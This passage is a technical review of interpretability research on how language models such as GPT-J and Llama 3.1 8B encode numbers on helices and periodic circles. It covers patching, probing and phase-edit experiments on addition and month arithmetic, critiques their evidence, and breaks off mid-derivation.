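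The period-100 circle gives every number below 100 its own angle, so it isn't obvious why a model would also have circles with smaller periods. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the AI company Goodfire of a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, calls this something of an open question and suggests that circles with large periods are imprecise. The angles support this. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so an error of more than 1.8 degrees gives the wrong number. If the period-10 circle determines the last digit, the remaining candidates are 36 degrees apart, so the period-100 circle can be off by up to 18 degrees.

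Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise think of the circles as a form of error correction. In a preliminary test, they fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but this method gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

### The patching test

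To change 37 to 42 in the "corrupted" prompt, 37+25, the edit replaces the hidden state on "37" at one layer with the fitted vector for 42, $C\,B(42)^{\top}$. The score is the rise in the logit of "67", the correct answer to the "clean" prompt, 42+25. Kantamneni and Tegmark average this rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that GPT-J solves, and repeat the test at every layer. Because the edit replaces the entire hidden state, it discards any information about the token that the nine functions don't capture. It also changes the line and all the circles at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any single circle.

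Unlike a hit rate, this score leaves out the logit of 62, the answer GPT-J gives without the edit. If the edit raised the logit of 67 from 8 to 15 while that of 62 stayed at 16, the score would be a fairly good 7, but GPT-J would still answer 62. A full-layer patch at the input to the first layer can't fail this way, because it turns the prompt into 42+25, which GPT-J solves. A patch with the fitted helix could, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report no hit rate for it.

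The two measures moved in opposite directions elsewhere in their study. When they replaced some of GPT-J's neurons with their average values, the correct answer's logit went up on average, but the model got fewer sums right. They guess that the change raises the answer's logit a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. They switched from logits to accuracy for that experiment.

### Results on six tasks

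Kantamneni and Tegmark compared patching in the helix with patching the full layer, the first nine principal components, and two other fits. One of these fits used the circles without the line, and the other used the powers $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$ in place of the helix's nine functions. They tested the patches on addition and on five tasks with a single number. The table shows how much each patch raised the correct answer's logit, with the share of the full-layer patch's rise in brackets.

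| Task | Full layer | Principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 (74%) | 7.21 (86%) | 6.83 (82%) | 3.09 (37%) |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 (83%) | 7.05 (95%) | 6.52 (88%) | 2.93 (39%) |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 (96%) | 4.55 (83%) | 4.25 (78%) | 4.55 (83%) |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 (85%) | 5.16 (66%) | 4.85 (62%) | 4.84 (62%) |
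| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.00 (102%) | 1.11 (113%) | 1.12 (114%) | 0.88 (90%) |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 (71%) | 4.56 (68%) | 4.34 (65%) | 2.98 (44%) |

Every figure is a maximum over layers, so the two numbers used to calculate a percentage may come from different layers. For addition, the full-layer patch scores at most 8.34 at the layer where the helix does best, so the helix recovers at least 86% there. It may recover less at other layers. The fits are much worse at the input to the first layer than one layer later, so GPT-J's first layer seems to matter for putting numbers into helical form.

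The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but less than half its effect on addition. A polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times between 0 and 99, while the last digit goes through ten full cycles, so the polynomial can describe a number's approximate size but not its last digit. The helix's advantage must therefore come mainly from its periodic terms. Leaving out the linear term reduces the effect by only 0.38 logits, partly because the sine of period 100 overlaps with it.

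The helix does worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation $x - a = 0$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representation of numbers may have structure that the helix doesn't capture. The polynomial does exactly as well as the helix on division by 5, where the answer depends mostly on the number's size, since every number from 40 to 44 gives 8.

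Surprisingly, the helix recovers a smaller share for the equation $x - 42 = 0$ than for addition, even though solving the equation only requires copying 42. GPT-J may copy the number partly by using information specific to the token "42", which a smooth formula for all numbers would leave out.

For $a \bmod 2$, three of the partial patches score above 100%, but the entire effect is only about one logit and the table has no error bars, so we can't conclude much from the helix's excess of 0.13.

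### Controls and the removal test

A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix after shuffling the order of the numbers. Patching in this version had no meaningful effect. In another test, they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched only the other 20%. The helix and the circles still outperformed the principal components, so the formula can produce a usable hidden state for a number that was not in the fit. They got similar results when they patched the second number in the sum.

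They also fitted a line and a period-100 circle to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This supports a continuous shape, but it only shows where the hidden states lie, not how GPT-J responds to them.

Shuffling is a weak control because it destroys the order of the numbers along with the periods. A helix with the numbers in order but unrelated periods, such as 3, 7, 9 and 90, would test the choice of periods directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't list such a control, but they did fit smaller helices and, for each size, kept the periods with the highest average patching score. The best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

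The removal test deleted only the helix directions from the hidden state on the first number. This hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole hidden state. If GPT-J had a usable copy of the number outside the helix at that token, deleting only the helix should have done less damage.

The removal test lacks an obvious comparison with deleting the first nine principal components, or another set of directions with as much variation, to see whether that does less damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and controls that patch unrelated states. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the ablation and a version of the new prompts, so their case for the helix on the input tokens is stronger than it would be with the 86% alone.

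### The sum at the last token

The equals sign is the last token of the prompt, so GPT-J has to produce the answer there. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the hidden states at this token with a helix for $a$, a helix for $b$, a helix for $a+b$, and combinations of these, then patched in the fitted vectors as before. At some layers, patching in the nine-term helix$(a+b)$ fit raised the correct answer's logit more than patching in the first 27 principal components did. GPT-J therefore appears to represent the sum in the same form as $a$ and $b$.

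The line matters more here because sums go up to 198. The numbers 42 and 142 have identical angles on all four circles, and only the line separates them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how individual neurons affect the logits of possible answers, they often found a period of 200 as well, which could also separate such pairs.

They propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer:

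1. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$, with help from a few heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, again with a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the good fit of helix$(a+b)$ "compelling evidence" for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the fit is weaker in Llama. But any method, including a large lookup table, would give the same fit if it left the sum in the model's usual number format. Evidence for the Clock specifically has to come from the components that combine $a$ and $b$.

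### Heads and MLPs

Kantamneni and Tegmark measured two effects for each component at the last token. The total effect is the rise in the correct answer's logit when they patch in the component's output from the clean prompt. The direct effect counts only what that output adds to the logit without passing through later components. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect influences the answer mostly through later layers. The direct effects of the MLPs add up to 8.20 logits and those of attention to 1.20, so most of the direct contribution to the answer comes from MLPs.

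Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of patching all the heads, and 11 of its 28 MLPs account for 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs.

| Components | Layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 11 heads | 9–14, plus 16 and 18 | Copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token |
| 4 mixed heads | 15–18 | Pass on the helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ |
| 4 MLPs | 14, 16, 17, 18 | Build the helix for $a+b$ |
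| 7 MLPs | 19–23, 26, 27 | Turn the helix for $a+b$ into logits |
| 5 heads | 24–26, plus 19 | Add the helix for $a+b$ to the logits |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the heads' roles by restricting each head to its own. The eleven copying heads could output only fitted helices for $a$ and $b$, and the five late heads could output only the fitted helix for $a+b$ and affect only the logits. The twenty heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect, or about two thirds of the effect of all 448 heads. They still kept 70% when the four mixed heads were also forced into one of the other two groups, so the evidence for a separate mixed group is weak.

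The mixed heads are the only heads that might help form the sum. The other heads either copy the inputs or pass on a finished sum, which leaves the MLPs to do most of the adding.

From layer 14 to 18, helix$(a+b)$ reproduces more and more of each MLP's effect, and most of that effect goes through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the helix fits the MLPs' outputs less well, and more of their effect goes straight to the logits. This is consistent with the earlier MLPs building the sum and the later ones converting it into an answer.

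### What the neurons respond to

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at single neurons because an MLP's outputs don't show which information it started from. Each MLP in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons. A neuron computes a preactivation, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and passes it through a nonlinear function. Patching every neuron would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect from gradients and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the neurons in the model. With all the other neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

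The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The most common periods in $a+b$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same as in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each preactivation with

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right],$$

where the $c$'s set the size of each term and the $d$'s set where each wave peaks. This takes 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, for a pattern over as many as 10,000 sums. When they put the fitted values in place of the real ones, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of its performance, which would mean about 60% of prompts correct. This is the nearest thing in the study to a hit rate, and it is a demanding test, because thousands of approximations have to work together to produce the right token.

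The fits also differ between the two groups of MLPs, depending mostly on the terms in $a$ and $b$ before layer 19 and mostly on the terms in $a+b$ from layer 19 on. About 700 neurons supply 80% of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of these neurons are after layer 18. These results support the account of where GPT-J forms the sum, with evidence from the MLPs' inputs as well as their outputs.

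### The missing step

The central operation of the Clock is still an inference. To add two angles, a network needs products such as $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers on one circle. A weighted sum can't multiply, but the nonlinear function in a neuron can produce products indirectly. Squaring a sum of two cosines, for example, gives the cross term

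$$2\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) + \cos(\theta_a-\theta_b).$$

The Clock requires the first part. The second part depends on the difference between the numbers, so other neurons would have to cancel it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses an identity of this kind, but they couldn't isolate the computation. They know the inputs and outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fairly well, but not how the MLPs compute one from the other. They also take the existence of the Pizza method as a sign that a large model might combine several methods.

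*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder when divided. Together, many such neurons would favour the right answer without any general procedure for addition.

The two accounts overlap. For example, a neuron with a preactivation of period 10 that responds only near the peak of its wave would fire for sums ending in, say, 6, 7 or 8, and could be described as part of a Clock or as a rule about last digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that in Llama 3 8B, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the circuit for the hundreds digit and a neuron for even results belongs to the circuit for the units digit, though it calls the evidence preliminary. Deciding between the accounts would require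 showing how the neurons in the middle MLPs jointly turn two angles into a third. Feucht and colleagues later came closer to this in Llama 3.1 8B by sorting a small set of neurons according to the period they handle.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises the further doubt that circuits that leave out carrying may be incidental to what the model does, since carrying is essential to the usual method of addition. This objection is weaker against the Clock than against a circuit that handles each digit separately. In 37+25, the period-10 circle gives the last digit, 2, and the period-100 circle gives 223.2 degrees, the angle for 62. That angle already includes the carried ten, so the Clock doesn't need a separate carry step.

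### Errors of ten

GPT-J's mistakes offer another check on this account. More than half of its wrong answers are numbers, and of these, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. The helix makes such errors likely. If GPT-J scored answers with a sum of cosines, like the small network in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, and weighted its four circles equally, the correct answer would score 4. An answer off by ten would score 3.81, because it matches on three circles and is 36 degrees away on the fourth, while an answer off by one would score 1.12.

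Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered whether GPT-J gives answers that are ten too low because it fails to carry. If so, these errors should come mostly from sums in which the last digits add up to ten or more. A chi-squared test found no significant sign of this, and they regard the idea as falsified, although a nonsignificant result is not enough to rule it out. They think the errors more likely arise in the final step, from helix to logits. GPT-J's logits for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten and tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why an answer ten too low is more common than one ten too high.

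A model that stored the tens and units digits separately would also often be off by ten. The errors therefore fit a base-ten representation of the answer, but they don't help show that GPT-J computed the answer by adding angles.

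## Shifting digit circles and filtering number frequencies

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. For example, if the correct total is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831.

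Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers is larger when they differ in only one digit. It got 94% of the pairs right when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it compared positions on a line, it should have done worse on close pairs like 121 and 122 than on distant ones like 121 and 821. Levy and Geva suspected that the model represents each digit separately, and tested this by rotating one digit's circle while leaving the others unchanged.

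### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva trained a separate circular probe for each digit. For 375, the tens-digit probe should send the hidden state to the point for 7, at 252 degrees, whatever the other digits are. To read the digit back, they convert the angle of the probe's output into a number from 0 to 9:

$$\text{digit} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(Ph),$$

where $P$ is the probe, $h$ the hidden state, and atan2 the function that gives the angle of a point. This tens-digit circle is a stepped version of the period-100 circle in the helix. The helix spreads the numbers 370 to 379 from 252 to 284.4 degrees, while the digit circle puts all ten at 252.

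The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on another 200, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama has one token for each number up to 999. Mistral has one token per digit, so the hidden state on the last digit can contain the earlier digits only if attention has moved them there. On average from layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%, and probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time.

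These probes read all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state, whereas Engels and colleagues reduced them to five to limit overfitting. The probes decode digits correctly on the test numbers, but later layers may not use some of the probes' directions. This matters because the edit uses the same directions.

### Half a turn

Levy and Geva used the prompt "375 + 0 =", to which Llama 3 8B normally answers 375. At layer 3, they reversed the sign of the part of the number's hidden state that lies along the probe's two directions. This rotates the point by 180 degrees, which is five steps on a circle of ten digits, so the digit $v$ should become $v + 5$, minus 10 if the sum is above 9. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

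Unlike the edits that insert a target value, this is a true rotation by a fixed angle. But Levy and Geva also enlarged the reversed part by a factor of 19. If $p$ is the part of $h$ in the probe's plane, the edited state is, on the most direct reading of their description,

$$h' = h - p - 19p.$$

They searched for the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, and chose 19. They reasoned that the model may represent the number in more than one way, and that a larger component would have more influence.

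The experiment flipped each digit of every number from 0 to 999. A result counts as an exact hit only if the chosen digit moves by five and the other digits stay the same.

| Digit flipped | Exact hit | "Close" to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, and an edit along a straight number line produced the target less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles have a specific effect on the answer, though most edits don't produce the target.

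Levy and Geva define an answer as "close" if it is nearer to the target than an error of one in the edited digit. For the units digit, only the exact answer would meet this definition, yet the table has 50% close and 15% exact. Errors of exactly one must therefore count as close, as their discussion of the results also suggests. For the hundreds digit, any number within 100 of the target is then close, and a random number below 1,000 would qualify about a fifth of the time.

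For the units digit, the remaining 35% of answers were off by exactly one, an average of 17.5% for each neighbour of the target. The model was therefore no more likely to give the target than one of the numbers next to it.

The period-2 circle could explain this. Like the change from 37 to 42, changing 375 to 370 on the helix takes half a turn on both the period-10 and the period-2 circle. Levy and Geva's edit turns only the period-10 circle, so the edited state may encode both a final 0 and an odd number. The model might then answer 369 or 371, the odd numbers closest to 370. Levy and Geva don't report how often, across all edits, the answer stays odd when the original was odd, which would test this explanation.

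Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Levy and Geva's study as one with "limited causal results". They don't elaborate, but the experiment has several clear limitations. At most 15% of the edits hit the target, and only after a 19-fold enlargement that puts the hidden state far outside its normal range. Levy and Geva probed Mistral but edited only Llama 3 8B, at one layer and by one angle. A shift of 36 degrees, which should add one to the digit, would have tested the order of the digits around the circle more directly. The prompt also requires no real arithmetic, so a hit shows that the model uses the circle to copy a digit but doesn't show that it uses the circle to add.

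Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have secondary representations of the number besides the digit circles, or that some information leaves the token before layer 3. Feucht and colleagues also needed a large scaling factor, using a factor of ten when they later set the phases of sums in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Removing frequencies

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed whole frequency bands instead of rotating a digit circle. They used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model solved 99.74% of new problems such as "Put together 15 and 93."

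Their filter acts on the output of an attention or MLP step at the last token:

1. Multiply the output $x$ by the matrix $W$ that turns hidden states into logits for the numbers 0 to 520.
2. Split these 521 logits into waves with a Fourier transform $F$. Wave number $k$ has period $520/k$.
3. Choose a band to remove. Waves from number 50 upwards, with periods of 10.4 or less, count as high frequency, and the longer ones as low frequency.
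4. Replace $x$ with the nearest vector $y$ that contributes nothing to the logits in that band:

$$\min_y \lVert x - y\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BFWy = 0,$$

where $B$ selects the unwanted waves.

A wave over the candidate answers $n$ has the form $A\cos(2\pi n/T - \varphi)$. A phase edit changes $\varphi$, which moves the peak to another number, whereas the filter sets $A$ to zero, which deletes the wave and its peak. We can predict what kind of mistake the filter will cause, but not which number the model will give.

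Zhou and colleagues applied the filters to the attention steps, the MLPs, or both, and measured accuracy on the test problems.

| Filtered outputs | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

They conclude that the MLPs mainly use long periods (low frequencies) to approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly uses short periods (high frequencies) to determine remainders, such as the last digit. The number of deleted directions can't explain this pattern, because the low-frequency filter does far more damage to the MLPs than the high-frequency filter, even though it removes only about 100 directions rather than about 420.

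The last row shows that the division between attention and the MLPs is less clear. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but doing so when they have also been removed from attention lowers it by another 51. The MLPs must therefore carry short-period information that can partly substitute for attention's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both take part in this step.

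The filter can also miss periodic signals because it defines a wave by its direct effect on the logits. An early layer could pass a period-10 signal to a later layer along directions that don't directly affect the logits, and the filter would leave it in place.

### How two waves make 108

Filtering low frequencies out of the MLPs caused errors that were multiples of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. Filtering high frequencies out of attention caused only errors smaller than 6.

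Zhou and colleagues' example, 15 + 93 = 108, shows why. Suppose a wave of period 10 peaks correctly at 108 and a wave of period 520 peaks slightly too high, at 111. If both waves have equal weight, the candidates score as follows (the misplaced peak and the weights are invented for illustration).

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 520 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1.0000 | 0.9877 | 1.9877 |
| 107 | 0.8090 | 0.9988 | 1.8078 |
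| 108 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 1.9993 |
| 109 | 0.8090 | 0.9997 | 1.8087 |
| 111 | −0.3090 | 1.0000 | 0.6910 |
| 118 | 1.0000 | 0.9964 | 1.9964 |

The long wave alone gives 111, which is three too high. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.7 degrees apart on it, so it barely separates them. The short wave alone fits 98, 108 and 118 equally well. Together they give 108, the candidate closest to 111. If the long wave peaked at 114 instead, 118 would be closer than 108 and the answer would be ten too high.

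Two tests with a single wave are consistent with this. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave in every attention and MLP output, 99.6% of the model's answers were correctly odd or even. When they kept only the period-520 wave, about 96.5% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct sum.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, without first training it on text. This model reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no strong short-period waves. Its wrong answers were off by at most two, so its errors resemble those of the text-trained model with its high frequencies filtered out. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it was given the text-trained model's number embeddings, the vectors that represent each number before the first layer. This suggests that the periodic number vectors learned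 from text help a network learn exact addition, though those vectors also contain information other than the waves.

The filtering results apply to a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Zhou and colleagues report similar waves and errors in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they only prompted with four examples, but they report no filtering results for these models. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) used a related deletion in small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. Keeping only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP's activity preserved the models' solution.

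### Waves that a classifier can't read

Zhou and colleagues supported their account partly with the spectrum of the number embeddings, which has peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four of them later wrote *Convergent Evolution* with a fifth author. In that study, an LSTM had a strong period-10 wave but no readable last digit. For it, Fu and colleagues measured spectra, trained classifiers on the embeddings, and changed the models' training, but they did not edit hidden states.

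One experiment replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurs overall. The model's number representations still had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but a linear classifier could no longer recover the last digit from them. The counts of each number in the text have the same peaks. When number sequences were swapped in from other documents, the classifier got 29% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on last digits, compared with 85% for normal text. Models seem to need the connection between numbers and the surrounding words to group numbers cleanly by last digit.

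This weakens the evidence from the embedding spectrum but not the evidence from the filters, because filtering changed the answers. Fu and colleagues come closest to testing whether models use the periodic structure in their embeddings when they train two of their models further on addition. The model first trained on normal text learned addition faster than the one first trained on random numbers, but the two also differ in everything else they had learned about numbers.

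Their classifiers recover a number's last digit and parity perfectly from its Llama 3 8B embedding, but do no better than chance on its remainder after division by seven.

### Phase edits since 2025

Editing a circle that can be read from a model's hidden states does not always change the answer as intended. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that also accepts images. Steering the Fourier features directly made the intended number the top answer in 52% of the edits in Llama. In Gemma, the rate was about 5%, roughly chance, at every layer and token tested. Yet Gemma's hidden states also form a circle arranged by the last digit of the result, which starts to appear at layer 35 and is clear by layer 38.

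Juan and colleagues then trained a search procedure to find directions that swap one answer for another, without requiring the directions to be periodic. In Llama, the 11 directions closest to the Fourier features recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the closest 11 recovered 23% and the other 11 only 7%, so most of the effect required both sets together. Juan and colleagues call the periodic pattern a signature of the number representation, not the basis on which the model acts.

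Two other studies edit digits without shifting a phase. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that directions for changing a digit in one context fail in another until a fitted rotation aligns them. The rotation maps one set of directions onto another, and its angle doesn't represent a digit. *Modular Arithmetic* intervenes on groups of MLP neurons and measures the probability of each possible combination of old and new digits. This reveals when an edit to the hundreds digit also disturbs the tens digit, even if the top answer stays the same.

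Part of the difference between Llama and Gemma may come from how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B produces 52 as one token, so the tens and units both have to affect the same prediction. Gemma produces the 5 and then the 2. Juan and colleagues took pairs of results with the same first digit and swapped the number only in directions that don't directly affect the digit logits. The first digit stayed the same and the second changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases.

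## How Llama adds months and weekdays: phase edits on the sum

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that it adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards, using the same components it uses to answer "6+8=". On this account, it finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A model could also get February by starting at August on a 12-month circle and making half a turn.

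Moving "August" to another point on its circle can't distinguish the two methods, because both then give the same new answer. Their predictions differ in other tests.

| | Turning the 12-month circle | Adding first, converting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that pass December | No harder than others | Possibly harder, since 14 isn't a month |
| Sums of 3 and 15 midway through the computation | Same point (March) | Different numbers |
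| Periods at the last token | 12 | 2, 5, 10 and longer base-ten periods |
| Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a month question | No particular answer | February |

Feucht and colleagues used questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. Durations went up to two full cycles, so the month questions included "twenty-four months after December".

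### Mistakes after December

Llama answered correctly whenever the month's number plus the duration was 12 or less. Its accuracy was 55% for larger sums, and 31% for sums above 24, where 12 has to be subtracted twice. Accuracy also fell past the end of the cycle for hours (from 100% to 61%) and weekdays (from 95% to 65%). On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so Feucht and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Llama treats the months as having a beginning and an end.

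However, every duration longer than a year also takes the answer past December, so these figures mix the difficulty of long durations with that of passing December. The published accuracies imply the following counts for durations of one cycle or less.

| | Correct within the cycle | Correct past its end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 66 of 66 | 52 of 78 (67%) |
| Weekdays | 20 of 21 (95%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
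| Hours | 300 of 300 | 259 of 276 (94%) |

Only months show a large drop here, and the prompt's wording also affects the results. With the prompt from Engels and colleagues, the closely related Llama 3 8B ranked the right month first in 143 of the same 144 combinations. The errors suggest that Llama converts a sum, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

Llama also does worse on explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than on the calendar versions, so if it does convert 14 to February, it probably doesn't use a general procedure for taking remainders.

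### Where the month and the duration meet

Feucht and colleagues first used full-layer patches to follow the inputs through the model. The duration reaches the last token at about layer 15. For example, copying the last token's hidden state at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should change the answer to Saturday, two days after Thursday. Such patches gave the expected answer 81% of the time. The starting day arrives slightly later, when the duration is already there, so copying the full hidden state then replaces both.

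To swap only one of them, they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch. Let $h_o$ be the hidden state in the original prompt and $h_c$ the one in the prompt that supplies the new value. The columns of the matrix $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. The patch

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

replaces the coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest of $h_o$ alone. Training compares the patched model's answer with the answer that the intended swap should give, then adjusts $R$ to bring the two closer. The model's own weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues trained $R$ on 3,584 pairs of prompts that Llama answers correctly and measured the hit rate on 512 more.

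For example, they might patch from "three months after January" into "one month after July". Swapping the starting month should give February, swapping the duration should give October, and swapping the result should give April. They trained separate directions for each swap. The table shows the best hit rates at layer 18, measured just before the MLP for the starting month and duration, and just after it for the result.

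| | Starting value | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition (first and second number) | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues report isolating both inputs to the three cyclic tasks with over 95% accuracy, but that figure is slightly too high for the starting month and hour. After the MLP, the hit rate for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

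A model that rotated a circle would also have to combine its inputs somewhere, so these results don't distinguish between the two methods. But the result of a plain sum becomes swappable at the same layer, which is a first hint of a shared mechanism. The match is incomplete because the two numbers in a plain sum are much harder to swap separately. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama has partly combined them before the layer 18 MLP. Swaps along learned directions can also succeed for misleading reasons, so the claim of shared addition needs other evidence.

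### No calendar circle until later

Feucht and colleagues looked for circles with the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues, fitted to five principal components. They found a circle for the starting month or day on its own token throughout the layers, but couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the result had become swappable. If Llama rotated the 12-month circle at layer 18, the last token should already have a circle of answers at that layer.

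The probe could have missed an earlier circle. Engels and colleagues found that the starting day and the duration hid the answer's circle in Mistral's principal components until they subtracted both. Feucht and colleagues did not subtract either. We'd expect the delay if Llama adds first and converts later, but swapping sums between calendar questions and plain addition is a better test.

### Moving a sum into another task

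Feucht and colleagues combined the directions they had learned for the result of a plain sum with those for the result of a calendar question, then patched along all of them. Patching from "6+8=" into any month question should make Llama answer "February". At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time, compared with 8%, 14% and 4% for random guesses. For months, the success rate was close to Llama's normal accuracy. The patched model didn't answer month or weekday questions with the number itself.

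The layers after 18 can therefore convert a number into a month. To test whether they normally receive a number, Feucht and colleagues patched the other way, from calendar questions into plain sums. If so, a patch from "six months after August" should make Llama answer 14, whatever the two numbers in the prompt add up to. Patches from month questions produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made Llama output a month.

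Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have March as the correct answer, yet the patches produced 3 for one and 15 for the other. A position on a 12-month circle can't distinguish these sums, because 15 is one full turn beyond 3. This is the strongest evidence that Llama adds numbers at this stage. Patches from hour questions into addition questions carry over the full sum in the middle layers but the hour left after wrapping in later layers, which shows when the model converts the sum to an hour.

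The answers that are 100 too high also fit a base-ten representation. Feucht and colleagues study periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase on every circle. They suggest that Llama never needs to represent hundreds in a calendar question because the sums are small. The patch would then leave the hundreds digit undetermined.

The swaps also help explain Llama's mistakes when the sum passes December. Among month questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into addition still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month (here June).

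### Setting the phases of the sum

These swaps copy everything that the learned directions contain, periodic or not. To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the last token of plain sums "a+b=", with both numbers between 1 and 199. For every period $T$ from 1 to 150, one probe predicted the sine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ and another the cosine. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Longer periods gave strong but more diffuse signals, and the team kept 50 and 100 from these. They then used the probes to make edits on calendar questions, which were not in the probes' training data.

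The edit first reads the current point on the circle:

$$\hat s = w_{\sin}\cdot h + b_{\sin}, \qquad \hat c = w_{\cos}\cdot h + b_{\cos}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\hat s^2 + \hat c^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token after layer 18, the $w$'s and $b$'s belong to the two probes, and $r$ is the radius. The edit then moves the point to the phase of the chosen sum $n'$:

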